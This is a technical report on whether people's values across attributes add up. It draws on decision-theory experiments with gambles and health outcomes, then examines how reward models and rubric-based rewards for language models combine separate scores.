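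Later experiments tested additivity more directly. In 1971 von Winterfeldt asked people about apartments that differed in distance from campus and in transport links. Their choices fitted an additive model when the outcomes were certain, but systematically violated additive independence when the apartments were prizes in gambles. Fischer's 1972 study of used cars also found that utilities derived from gambles were significantly non-additive. In 1974 Delbeke and Fauville designed a study to test additive independence, using holidays that varied in location and means of travel, and jobs that varied in type and salary. Their sample was small, but they found some violations even among people whose choices between certain outcomes were additive.

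The violations were easy to miss, since an additive model predicted people's overall choices well in most of these studies.

### Gasoline and ground beef

von Winterfeldt designed the 1976 experiment to find out how people violate the independence conditions and how consistently they do so. The subjects were 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California, all of whom could use both gasoline and ground beef. Each received $12 for three to five hours of work. They also played some of the gambles for real afterwards and could win up to 16 gallons of gasoline, 10 pounds of beef or $20.

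Each subject judged 45 pairs of gambles twice. For every pair, they marked the gamble they preferred, if any, rated the strength of the preference, and stated how much cash each gamble was worth to them.

To construct the pairs, von Winterfeldt first had the subject match two simple prospects, for instance by naming the sure amount of gasoline that was as good as a coin toss for 16 gallons or nothing. He then added the same beef prizes to both sides and checked whether the subject was still indifferent. If values are additive, the added beef cannot create a preference.

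The test of additive independence did not depend on the subject's matching, because 16 gallons of gasoline on heads is plainly as good as 16 gallons on tails. Adding 10 pounds of beef on tails to each prospect creates a balanced and an unbalanced gamble. In the balanced gamble, the subject wins gasoline on heads and beef on tails, and so always wins something. The unbalanced gamble gives both prizes on tails and nothing on heads. The table shows how people chose between the two gambles for three pairs of beef prizes, with 36 answers in each row.

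| Beef on the two sides of the coin | Preferred balanced gamble | No preference | Preferred unbalanced gamble | Extra cash value of balanced gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 pounds | 83% | 14% | 3% | $0.75 |
| 5 and 10 pounds | 59% | 22% | 19% | $0.90 |
| 0 and 10 pounds | 81% | 8% | 11% | $1.23 |

The shares preferring the balanced gamble were 72%, 53% and 78% when it was on the right of the page instead of the left. When the beef was the same on heads and tails, so that neither gamble was more balanced, people were indifferent in 106 of 108 answers.

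Gasoline and beef are substitutes by the paired-lottery test, even though gasoline does not make beef any less useful. The subjects said they wanted to win something however the coin landed, and they did not change their minds when von Winterfeldt pointed out that each prize was equally likely under both gambles. Economists call this preference multivariate risk aversion or correlation aversion, because the person dislikes gambles that group the good outcomes together and the bad outcomes together. The opposite preference, correlation seeking, marks complements.

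The cash values support the view that caution caused the preference for the balanced gamble. Eight of the 18 subjects priced sure bundles of gasoline and beef within about a dollar of the sum of the separate prices. The gap between a person's bundle prices and that sum had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how strongly the person preferred the balanced gamble. For some goods, the need to have them together would outweigh caution. In von Winterfeldt's example, most people would presumably prefer a coin toss for a pair of shoes or nothing to a coin toss for the left shoe or the right one.

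One subject was indifferent in all 90 items. He had worked out how the pairs were constructed, and said the stakes were too small for him to have a preference. When von Winterfeldt multiplied the prizes by ten, the subject became correlation averse, like most of the others. An interaction that comes from caution can therefore appear or disappear as the stakes change, unlike the interaction between a left and a right shoe, which are of little use separately whatever their price.

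### The matching bias

The items that depended on matching were harder to interpret. Each subject had named a sure amount of gasoline that was as good as the coin toss for 16 gallons. When subjects were offered the same two options again, with no beef in either, they preferred the sure amount in 80% of answers, though they had judged the two equal. They did so in 75% of answers to the corresponding question about a coin toss for 10 pounds of beef. Across all the arrangements, they preferred the sure amount about 67% of the time for each good.

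People still showed a preference for balance. Without gasoline, they chose the beef gamble over the sure beef in only 6% of answers. The share was 34% when both options also paid 16 gallons of gasoline on the losing side of the beef gamble's coin flip, and 6% again when the gasoline came on the winning side.

von Winterfeldt considers two explanations for the bias. People may start from the average payout of a gamble and adjust too little for their dislike of risk, so they name a sure amount that is too generous and later prefer it. But people who like risk would then show the opposite bias, and the subjects all leaned the same way. The other possibility is that people settle a tie by choosing whichever option is better on the attribute they care about most, such as certainty. The experiment could not decide between them. When von Winterfeldt showed subjects the inconsistency, several said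 that they had matched badly and would change the match.

This bias limits what the experiment can show about the other conditions. Under utility independence, a guaranteed bonus of gasoline should not affect the choice between a beef gamble and sure beef. But the sure beef's advantage grew from $0.53 with no gasoline to $1.76 with 16 guaranteed gallons. This difference was significant, but a similar trend in the gasoline questions was not. Von Winterfeldt does not treat utility independence as refuted.

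Subjects also violated the consistency rule behind expected utility, under which a prize that both gambles pay on tails should not affect the choice. The average violation was about $1.03, compared with $1.13 in the tests of how attributes combine. But the expected-utility violations followed no clear pattern beyond the matching bias. The evidence against additive independence is stronger because subjects deviated from it in a consistent direction, including in questions that needed no matching.

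### Money and years of life

More recent experiments on health have used larger samples. Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, gave 98 students in Rotterdam hypothetical choices that all started from €240,000 and 40 remaining years of life. In one question, the students chose between two coin tosses. The first offered either an extra €44,000 or an extra 7 years of life, and the second offered both or neither. About 76% chose the first.

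Over three such questions, more than 76% of choices were correlation averse, so the students treated money and longevity as substitutes. The results reversed when the same students faced losses. About 68% preferred an even chance of losing both €18,000 and 5 years of life or losing neither, rather than losing one or the other. The average over the three loss questions was also about 68%. In total, 79% of students gave mostly correlation-averse answers for gains, but only 29% did for losses.

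If the students had cared only about how much money and how many years they ended up with, their values would have had to switch from complements to substitutes at almost exactly the starting point the experimenters chose. They more likely judged changes from that point. They also avoided risk more often for gains in money alone or longevity alone (between 80% and 92% of choices) than for losses (roughly half). Students who avoided risk in a single attribute were also more likely to be correlation averse, which fits von Winterfeldt's explanation.

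However, there was little sign that students who were correlation averse for gains were more likely than others to be correlation seeking for losses. Of the 98 students, 53 showed both traits, and we would expect about 55 if the traits were unrelated. Attema and colleagues also caution that the reversal between gains and losses may be due to their particular design, and they recommend describing health outcomes as final levels when the aim is to decide what someone ought to do.

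Something similar could happen when experts write a rubric. A rubric can give points for including a warning or deduct them for leaving it out, and the two versions' scores can differ only by a constant. But experts asked about the warning as a gain might give different trade-offs from experts asked about its absence as a loss. A designer who found an interaction under one wording would need to check whether it also appears under the other.

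Other research has not settled how money interacts with health either. Attema and colleagues cite six studies in which extra money is worth more to people in better health, and four in which it is worth less. Viscusi and Evans wrote one study on each side, a year apart.

### Quality and length of life

The results are much more one-sided for quality and length of life. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, tested 121 students at the same university. In one question, students chose between two coin tosses. The first gave either 40 years at 40% of full health or 20 years at 60%. The second gave either 40 years at 60% or 20 years at 40%, so the longer life came with the better health. Over three such questions, students chose the second kind of gamble about 90% of the time, and 116 of the 121 chose it in most of their answers.

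Quality-adjusted life years predict this, because they are a product. With *V*(*q*)*W*(*t*) as the value of *t* years at quality *q*, the interaction between a better quality *q*₁ and a worse one *q*₀, and between a longer life *t*₁ and a shorter one *t*₀, is

$$V(q_1)W(t_1) + V(q_0)W(t_0) - V(q_1)W(t_0) - V(q_0)W(t_1) = [V(q_1)-V(q_0)]\,[W(t_1)-W(t_0)]$$

This is positive whenever better health and more years are both worth having. In the example, weighting each year by its stated quality gives an average of 16 healthy years when long life is paired with good health, and 14 when it is not.

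Caution cannot explain the students' choice, because it favors the gamble with the narrower spread. The gamble they preferred gives either 24 or 8 healthy years, while the one they rejected gives 16 or 12. Most of the students avoided risk when only one attribute varied, in 66% of choices about quality of life and 74% of choices about longevity. They still chose the wider spread here, which suggests that they valued good health more when they had longer to enjoy it.

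The students also said where they would rather bear an extra risk. In 73% of choices they preferred to face uncertainty about their health in a shorter life rather than a longer one, and in 63% they preferred to face uncertainty about their lifespan in poorer rather than better health. A product predicts both results if *V* and *W* both rise more slowly at higher levels, because a given risk to health then does more damage over more years, and a given risk to lifespan does more damage in better health. These answers therefore support the product form itself and also show that the interaction is positive.

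Attema and colleagues also tested a consequence of utility independence. They asked students to imagine living at 60% of full health and to choose the intensity of a risky treatment. At full intensity, the treatment was equally likely to raise their health to 100% or lower it to 50%. If quality of life is utility independent of longevity, a person should choose the same intensity however many years they have left. The average choice barely changed, from 64% intensity with 20 years left to 62% with 40. But only 32 students gave the same answer for 20, 30 and 40 years, and 27 of those chose an extreme answer each time. When the experimenters repeated one treatment question, only 41% of students gave the same answer again. Because the answers were so noisy, the stable average is weak evidence that individuals satisfy the condition.

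The product form also has exceptions. Attema and colleagues cite older research in which people did not want to live beyond a certain time in very poor health. For them, extra years are good in one health state and bad in another, so their preferences violate even preferential independence. Other people would not give up any time for better health when they had only a short time left.

The Rotterdam experiments show that the same attribute can be a substitute for one thing and a complement to another. Students treated extra years of life as a substitute for extra money, but other students at the same university treated length of life as a complement to quality of life.

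### The Health Utilities Index

Some health economists build interactions into the scores they use to compare treatments. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 describes a person's health on eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 possible health states. The index combines the attributes using the multiplicative form.

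*Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) estimated a version for Japan from interviews with 774 people. It used disutility, the loss from perfect health, on a scale where the worst possible state has a disutility of 1. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*, which applies the same approach to urinary problems, explains that disutility is used because people find it easier to imagine having one severe problem and no others. The usual multiplicative formula is applied to disutilities instead of utilities, so each attribute's weight is the disutility of having it at its worst and the rest at their best. The weights, which would add up to 1 if the attributes were additive, ranged from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for cognition and added up to 4.50. The interaction constant *c*, the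 counterpart of *k*, was −0.998.

A negative constant for disutilities means that each further problem lowers utility less than it would by itself. The attributes are therefore complements, since restoring one is worth more when the others are good. Because *c* is almost −1, the utility of a health state is very nearly the product of eight numbers, one for each attribute.

The effect is large. On the final scale, where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, the worst level of vision alone gives a utility of about 0.42, and the worst level of hearing alone gives about 0.54. For someone with both, subtracting the two losses from 1 would give −0.04, slightly worse than death, but the index gives 0.22. Restoring full hearing adds 0.46 for someone who can see perfectly and only 0.19 for someone with the worst vision.

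People may exaggerate the harm of a single problem when an interviewer draws attention to it, which would make the sum of the weights too high. But for the true values to be additive, the weights would have to be 4.5 times too large on average, and it is hard to see how exaggeration alone could do that. The exact constant is less certain, because most of the answers were ratings on a visual scale, which Noto and colleagues converted into utilities using curves fitted to only three health states. They also assumed the multiplicative form, whose single constant makes every pair of attributes complements, so we can't tell from their data whether some pair is an exception.

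As a check, they asked another 263 people to value 53 health states directly. Agreement between those answers and the index was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The index also differs between countries. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) presents the original Canadian version, which puts the worst state at −0.36, while the Japanese version puts it at −0.002. The EQ-5D, a questionnaire many countries recommend for the same purpose, often uses a linear sum.

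### What elicitation errors can explain

People often contradict themselves in these experiments. Students in the study of money and longevity gave the same answer to a repeated question 77% of the time, and those in the study of quality and length of life did so 75% of the time. Von Winterfeldt's subjects were steadier. They gave the same answer 78% of the time and completely reversed their preference only 8% of the time. In the remaining cases, they switched between indifference and a preference.

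However, random mistakes of this kind do not create an apparent interaction in the group results. Suppose each answer has the same probability *e* of being a slip. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*), so agreement of 77% implies that *e* is about 13%. Slips pull every percentage towards 50%. Without them, the 77% of choices that kept gains in money and longevity separate would be about 86%, and the 68% that combined losses would be about 74%. Random error is a bigger problem for classifying individuals, because each person gave only three answers.

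Systematic errors are more serious because they can make additive values look non-additive. An analyst who relied on a single match in the gasoline experiment would have recorded a strong violation even when no second attribute was present. Standard sequences and other trade-off tests consist mainly of matches, so they are open to similar errors unless the bias is the same in every comparison and cancels out. The paired lotteries avoid matching but are sensitive to stakes and to the framing of gains and losses.

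None of these experiments measured how people value accuracy, safety or clarity in a written answer, so even a reliable result about gasoline or longevity would not show whether those attributes are complements, substitutes or additive. A rubric designer would have to test the actual criteria, preferably with both paired lotteries and trade-offs, because an interaction that appeared in both would be more trustworthy.

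## Which reward models assume that values add up?

Most reward models that score several qualities separately assume that values add up, because their last step is a sum. A model trained only on people's choices does not have to assume this, though it may still learn additive scores. Adding up scores for named attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, rules out any interaction between them, but adding up features that a neural network has learned does not, because one feature can depend on both attributes.

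| Design | What the sum runs over | Does it force named attributes to be additive? |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on choices | Learned features | No |
| Separate scores for named attributes | Attribute scores | Yes, for any one prompt |
| Rubric with a weighted sum | Criteria | Yes, apart from cut-offs |
| Several reward signals | Signals such as correctness and format | Yes |

### One network trained on choices

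The final layer of a reward model trained on choices computes a weighted sum. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write the score as

$$r(x, y) = w^\top \phi(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *φ* is a list of features that the network computes from both, and *w* holds the weights of the final layer. Google's Gemma 2B has 2,048 features, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

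The formula is a weighted sum of features the network learns, not of attributes such as correctness and clarity. The network could learn one feature that equals 1 when an answer is correct, and another that equals 1 only when it is both correct and clear. Weights of 6 and 4 on these features give the interacting values in the earlier table of medical answers: 0 for both wrong answers, 6 for the correct but unclear one, and 10 for the correct and clear one.

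Whether a network learns such a feature depends on which pairs people judged. Suppose the values in that table are Bradley-Terry scores. If two answers are both wrong and only one is clear, the clear one wins 98% of the time with the additive values and 50% of the time with the interacting ones, so a modest number of these pairs would be enough to distinguish the two sets of values. But if both answers are clear and only one is correct, the correct one wins more than 99.7% of the time with either set. A dataset of only such pairs would provide almost no evidence about the interaction, and the model's scores for clear but wrong answers would depend on how it happened to generalise.

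This design therefore works for both additive and non-additive values. But it requires that a single score can explain people's choices, which is impossible if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) suggest that ordinary RLHF may implicitly maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, with one term for each quality that annotators generally like, such as being informative or kind. They do not test this, and nothing in the formula or the training loss requires the reward to be such a sum.

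The main advantage of this design is that it needs only choices between answers, which are easier to collect than ratings on many attributes. Nobody has to decide in advance which attributes matter or how much. The drawback is that the design produces a score without giving reasons for it.

Luo and colleagues try to recover some of the reasons by splitting a learned reward into parts. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Each direction *wᵢ* can serve as a reward model by itself, and a weighted sum of directions gives an overall one:

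$$w = \sum_i k_i\,w_i$$

To fit the model to a new user, they compute the weights *kᵢ* from a small set of that user's choices, giving more weight to directions that predict those choices better. They call the result a decomposed reward model.

The parts do not correspond neatly to attributes. Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 directions for a Gemma-based model on chat quality, safety, humour and several other categories. One direction was the best at judging humour, picking the right answer 96% of the time, and tied for best at judging user-friendliness, at 80%. A model with the usual single output scored 69% and 51%. Only eight of the 100 directions came top in any category. Choosing the best direction after seeing the results also inflates the scores. With 80 examples in a category, the best of 100 directions that guessed at random would score about 64%. Chance could therefore explain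 some of the smaller gains, though not the 96%.

Principal components are uncorrelated across the data, but the value of one may still depend on another, just as the value of clarity may depend on accuracy even if their scores are uncorrelated. Summing over directions also doesn't make the reward additive in attributes, because a single direction can represent an interaction between two attributes.

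### Separate scores for named attributes

Designers can see what makes up a reward model's score if they train the model to rate named attributes and then combine the ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with ArmoRM, which rates every answer on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They argue that ratings contain information that is lost when only the preferred answer is recorded. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 produces the same choice as a pair rated 2 and 3.

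A second, smaller network called a gate computes 19 weights from the prompt. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, safety should get a large weight, while for a maths problem the attributes related to helpfulness should dominate. Most of the attribute scores also turned out to rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, just large enough to remove the correlation. The final score is

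$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,[\,r_i(x, y) - \lambda_i\,v(x, y)\,]$$

where *gᵢ* is the weight on attribute *i*, *rᵢ* is its score, *v* is the verbosity score and *λᵢ* is the size of the correction.

The weights depend on the prompt *x* but not on the answer *y*, so when training compares several answers to one prompt, the weights are constant and the formula is a weighted sum of the raw scores. The correction only changes the weight on verbosity. If a prompt gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and clarity a weight of 0.4, an extra point of clarity adds 0.4 to the total score whether the answer is right or wrong.

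ArmoRM's formula is right only if attributes are additively independent once the prompt is fixed, which is the conditional independence that Bacchus and Grove studied. Value must also be linear in the ratings, so that going from 1 to 2 on an attribute is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. Letting the weights vary doesn't guarantee either condition.

Interactions can still enter through the ratings. If raters refuse to call a wrong answer helpful, however clearly it is written, the helpfulness score reflects an interaction between correctness and clarity. So ArmoRM is additive in its 19 scores, but not necessarily in the qualities that affect those scores.

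RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a model about 40 times larger. Part of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model may come from extra data rather than the design, because Wang and colleagues started from that model and trained the new layers on further ratings and choices.

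The gate makes the weights harder to interpret, since it is a neural network too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, use the same weights for every prompt and compute them with a formula. Their reward model scores answers against ten safety rules, covering matters such as privacy and discrimination. For each rule *k*, they measure the entropy *Hₖ* of its ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings spread evenly over the scale. The weights are

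$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

With the default τ of 2, a rule gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule whose entropy is 1 higher. Li and colleagues chose this formula because high-entropy rules were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 across their datasets.

ENCORE ranked 88.5% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's, 85.5% for equal weights, and 82.7% for the best Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Almost all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, it rose by at most 2 points.

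The formula would give the right trade-offs only if values were additive and the entropy of a rule's ratings indicated its importance. There is little reason to expect entropy to indicate importance, because a rule that nearly every answer satisfies has low entropy and gets a large weight, even if breaking it does little harm. The sum also lets high scores on some rules make up for complete failure on another. With ten roughly equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, an answer that completely breaks one rule and satisfies the other nine gets about 0.9, while an answer that scores 0.85 on every rule gets 0.85. If the broken rule protects privacy, anyone who thinks that a serious breach of privacy ruins an answer would prefer the second answer.

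Ratings on many attributes are expensive to collect, so some designers combine them with ordinary choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network *f* with two final layers. One layer, *w*, outputs an overall score and learns from choices. The other, *M*, outputs a score for each attribute and learns from ratings *ρ*. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

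$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \text{sigmoid}\big(w^\top f(\text{chosen}) - w^\top f(\text{rejected})\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M^\top f(\text{answer}) - \rho \rVert^2$$

Afterwards the designer can use the overall score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of those two. The mean is additive in the attribute scores by construction, but the overall score need not be. Averaging the two halves any interaction between attribute scores that the overall score has learned. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies, the overall score alone worked about as well as the average of both. This suggests that the attribute ratings helped mainly by improving the shared features, and that including the mean in the final score contributed little.

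Zhang and colleagues also argue that scoring several attributes makes reward hacking harder, because the policy has to improve on all of them at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum value for the mean of the attribute scores. But in a mean, a gain on one attribute cancels an equal loss on another, so one attribute can score very poorly even when the mean is respectable.

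### Rubrics

Explicit aggregation, the standard rule for rubrics, rewards an answer with the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* writes the implicit alternative, in which a judge model *f* sees all the criteria *d*₁ to *dₖ* together and returns one rating, as

$$r(x, y) = f(x, y, \{d_1, \dots, d_k\})$$

The implicit formula does not restrict how values combine. A judge model could give no credit for a clear explanation of the wrong dose, or it could just count the criteria met, so the formula alone does not show whether the judge's ratings are additive.

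Explicit aggregation is right only if the value of meeting one criterion never depends on which others the answer meets. Advice on writing rubrics doesn't ensure this, because the independence it calls for concerns how criteria are checked. *Rubrics as Rewards* asks for criteria that a judge can assess in isolation, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes good criteria as "mutually independent units". A judge can decide whether an answer is clear without knowing whether it is correct, even if clarity is worthless in a wrong answer.

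An example rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards* shows the difference. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric's points are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 |
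| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 |
| Explains why the correction should be partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidosis | 2 |
| Ignores the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

Suppose an answer applies the formula, shows its working, uses the patient's data and then recommends the full 780 mEq. If the judge gives credit for the working, the answer scores 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10 of the 22 available points, or 0.45. A second answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation and cites none of the patient's data. It scores 9 points, or 0.41, which is less than the dangerous answer.

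The experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* used simpler weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, the dangerous answer still scores 0.45, but the safe one scores 0.49. A designer could widen the gap by giving the dose more weight, but no choice of weights can make the calculation count for less when the recommended dose is dangerous than when it is safe.

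Two later designs depart from a simple sum. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) weights criteria at 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by severity, subtracts penalties and sets any negative total to zero. That floor creates a small interaction, because an answer whose penalties far exceed its credits gains nothing by meeting one more criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026) goes further and cancels the credit for met criteria if the judge confirms a serious error.

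Some methods that researchers call nonlinear are still additive. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes two common examples. Before adding the judge's scores, one converts each score to a yes or no, and the other converts each to a probability. Both transform each criterion's score separately, so neither can represent an interaction between criteria.

### Several reward signals

Developers often train a policy on several rewards at once, such as an automatic check of correctness, a check of format and a penalty for length. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, the general practice is to add them up, often with fixed weights:

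$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains AI agents to write research reports, is a typical case. Its reward is 0.5 times a rubric score, plus 0.2 times a format score, 0.2 times a citation score and 0.1 times a search score. The rubric score is itself a weighted mean, so the reward is additive at two levels.

The weights fix how much of a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, going from no credit to full credit on citations makes up for losing 0.4 on the rubric score, because 0.2 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.4. This is right only if good citations add as much value to a report with poor content as to one with good content. Many readers would disagree, since careful citations do little for a report that doesn't answer the question.

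The training method then uses only the total. In the popular Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that if designers add the rewards before this step, answers with equal totals get the same signal, whatever their individual rewards. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that linear totals can hide differences in helpfulness and harm.

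Liu and colleagues point out a further loss of information. Suppose GRPO compares two answers using two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer gets neither reward, the other gets the same signal (about 0.71) whether it gets one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, so the signal is about 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

This changes the exchange rates but does not introduce interactions. Within one group of answers, GDPO's signal before its final rescaling is

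$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k}\,r_k + \text{constant}$$

where *sₖ* is the standard deviation of reward *k* in the group. It is still a weighted sum, with weights that vary from group to group.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on using software tools shows why that can matter. The policy earns up to 3 points for correct tool calls, loses up to 3 for wrong ones, and earns 1 point for following the required format. A perfect call therefore gets 4 points in the right format and 3 in the wrong one. But if the software cannot read a badly formatted call, the 3-point call is useless, and correctness and format are strong complements.

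### How common is each design in 2026?

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing rubric methods use fixed weighted sums.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also presents the weighted sum as the basic formula, but its table lists one for only two of 19 methods, including *Rubrics as Rewards*. Another method, for mathematics and code, multiplies the scores of the steps in a solution, which makes sense if one wrong step makes the result wrong. Many of the other labels, such as "decomposed" and "multi-dimensional", don't show whether the method ends by adding up the scores.

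Networks trained on choices remain common too. Chen and colleagues write that existing approaches typically use reward models with a single output or a judge model's overall verdict. Li and colleagues describe a shift in safety work towards detailed ratings of named attributes, but they do not estimate its size.

These are all researchers' descriptions of their field, not counts. They also provide little information about commercial models, because leading AI companies rarely publish their full reward formulas.

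### Why designers add scores up

Designers give three main reasons for adding separate scores: the reward is easier to interpret, takes few resources to build, and gives the policy more to learn from.

A sum is easy to interpret because each part's contribution is visible. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward model that bases 40% of an answer's score on helpfulness and 60% on its length. A designer who can see these weights can remove the length term, but one who sees only a single score would miss the problem. When a rubric uses a weighted sum, anyone can work out which criteria made two answers' scores differ.

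However, the written weights only partly determine the trade-off that the policy faces. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measures how much a judge's average score for a criterion rises when an answer really meets it. If the rise is 0.9 for one criterion and 0.45 for another, the first has twice the influence even when the designer weights them equally. In one dataset, where judges could give only 0 or 1, the rise averaged 0.71 but varied widely (standard deviation about 0.37).

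A stronger argument for using a sum is that it takes little work. It needs only one weight per criterion, and those weights may not need much care. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge model wrote for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point either way. The fixed weights also made the results easier to reproduce.

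The third reason is that a sum gives partial credit. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a policy meets each of them half the time, independently. On average, one answer in 1,024 meets all ten. If the reward required all ten and the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, about 98% of the groups would contain no rewarded answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them. With a sum, an answer that meets seven criteria can score higher than one that meets four, so the policy can learn from almost every group.

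A sum is also less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, an answer that meets all ten loses about 5% of its reward on average under a sum with equal weights. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would get no reward about 40% of the time.

Some of these benefits come from having separate criteria rather than from adding up their scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* warns that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", and it got its best overall results from implicit aggregation, which also uses a readable checklist. In another test, policies trained on the full rubric scored 37.2% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, while those trained on essential criteria alone scored 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance did not lower the score (38.8%), so broad coverage seems to have helped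 more than precise weights.

Huang and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums did better on average than rules based on vetoes or on the lowest score, across all three models they trained. A designer can therefore have good reasons to use an additive reward without believing that human values are additive.

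## How can a reward model be tested, and what has been measured?

An analyst can test a reward model with the same four outcomes used in the paired lotteries: an answer with both attributes good, one with only the first good, one with only the second good, and one with neither. This is easier than testing a person because a reward model outputs a number for every answer, so the analyst can compare the numbers directly without asking about gambles. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test on a reward model trained for language. Researchers have measured parts of it, and two papers rely instead on the correlation between scores, which is a different quantity.

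### The four-version test

Suppose a prompt asks how much of a medicine to take, and the attributes are correctness and clarity. The analyst writes a correct and clear answer, then edits it to make three more: one with muddled wording, one with the wrong dose, and one with both faults. The reward model scores all four as replies to the same prompt. The interaction is

$$D = r(\text{both}) + r(\text{neither}) - r(\text{first only}) - r(\text{second only})$$

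The scores might be:

| | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Correct answer | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Here *D* is 2.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.2. Clarity adds 1.5 points to the correct answer but only 0.3 to the wrong one, a difference of 1.2. Starting from correctness gives the same difference, since it adds 1.6 points to the clear answer and 0.4 to the unclear one. Because *D* is positive, the attributes are complements in the reward. A negative *D* would make them substitutes, and a *D* of zero would make them additive, at least at these levels.

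The interaction of 1.2 is large relative to the attributes' own effects in this example, where clarity adds 0.9 points on average and correctness adds 1.0. If *D* were 0.05, adding separate contributions for clarity and correctness would describe the four scores almost perfectly.

The number of versions grows quickly with more attributes but remains manageable. For ten attributes, the analyst could write one answer that is good on all of them, ten answers that each fail on one, and 45 that each fail on two. Those 56 versions are enough to calculate *D* for every pair. But they only show how two attributes interact when the other eight are good, and the pair might interact differently when some of the others are bad.

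If a rubric uses a weighted sum, *D* between two criteria is zero by construction, except where cut-offs apply, so editing the answers it scores tests the judge's verdicts rather than the aggregation rule. The test is most informative for a network trained on choices, because its formula does not determine whether *D* is zero.

### Why training responds to *D*

Training raises the average reward over all the answers a policy gives. *D* affects that average in the same way that the interaction affects the expected utility of a lottery, so it determines how much the average depends on which attributes occur together. Suppose two policies are each correct half the time and clear half the time. Every answer from the first policy is either both correct and clear or neither, and its average reward is 1.05. Every answer from the second is either correct or clear but not both, and its average is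 0.45. The gap of 0.6 is half of *D*, as in the paired lotteries. If *D* were zero, the two averages would be equal and training would not favour either policy.

*D* also affects how much reward a policy gains from improving one attribute. With the scores above, a policy that is correct 25% of the time gains 0.6 points per answer by switching from muddled to clear wording, while one that is correct 90% of the time gains 1.38. Under an additive reward, both would gain the same amount.

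Bradley-Terry training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, but this constant cancels in *D*, which adds two scores and subtracts two. Dividing all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, as GRPO does, scales *D* by the same factor. Other adjustments can change *D* more seriously. Capping the reward at 1.0, for instance, lowers the best answer's score in the example from 2.0 to 1.0 and *D* from 1.2 to 0.2. The analyst should therefore compute *D* from the final number that the training algorithm receives.

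### Why *D* may not match people's values

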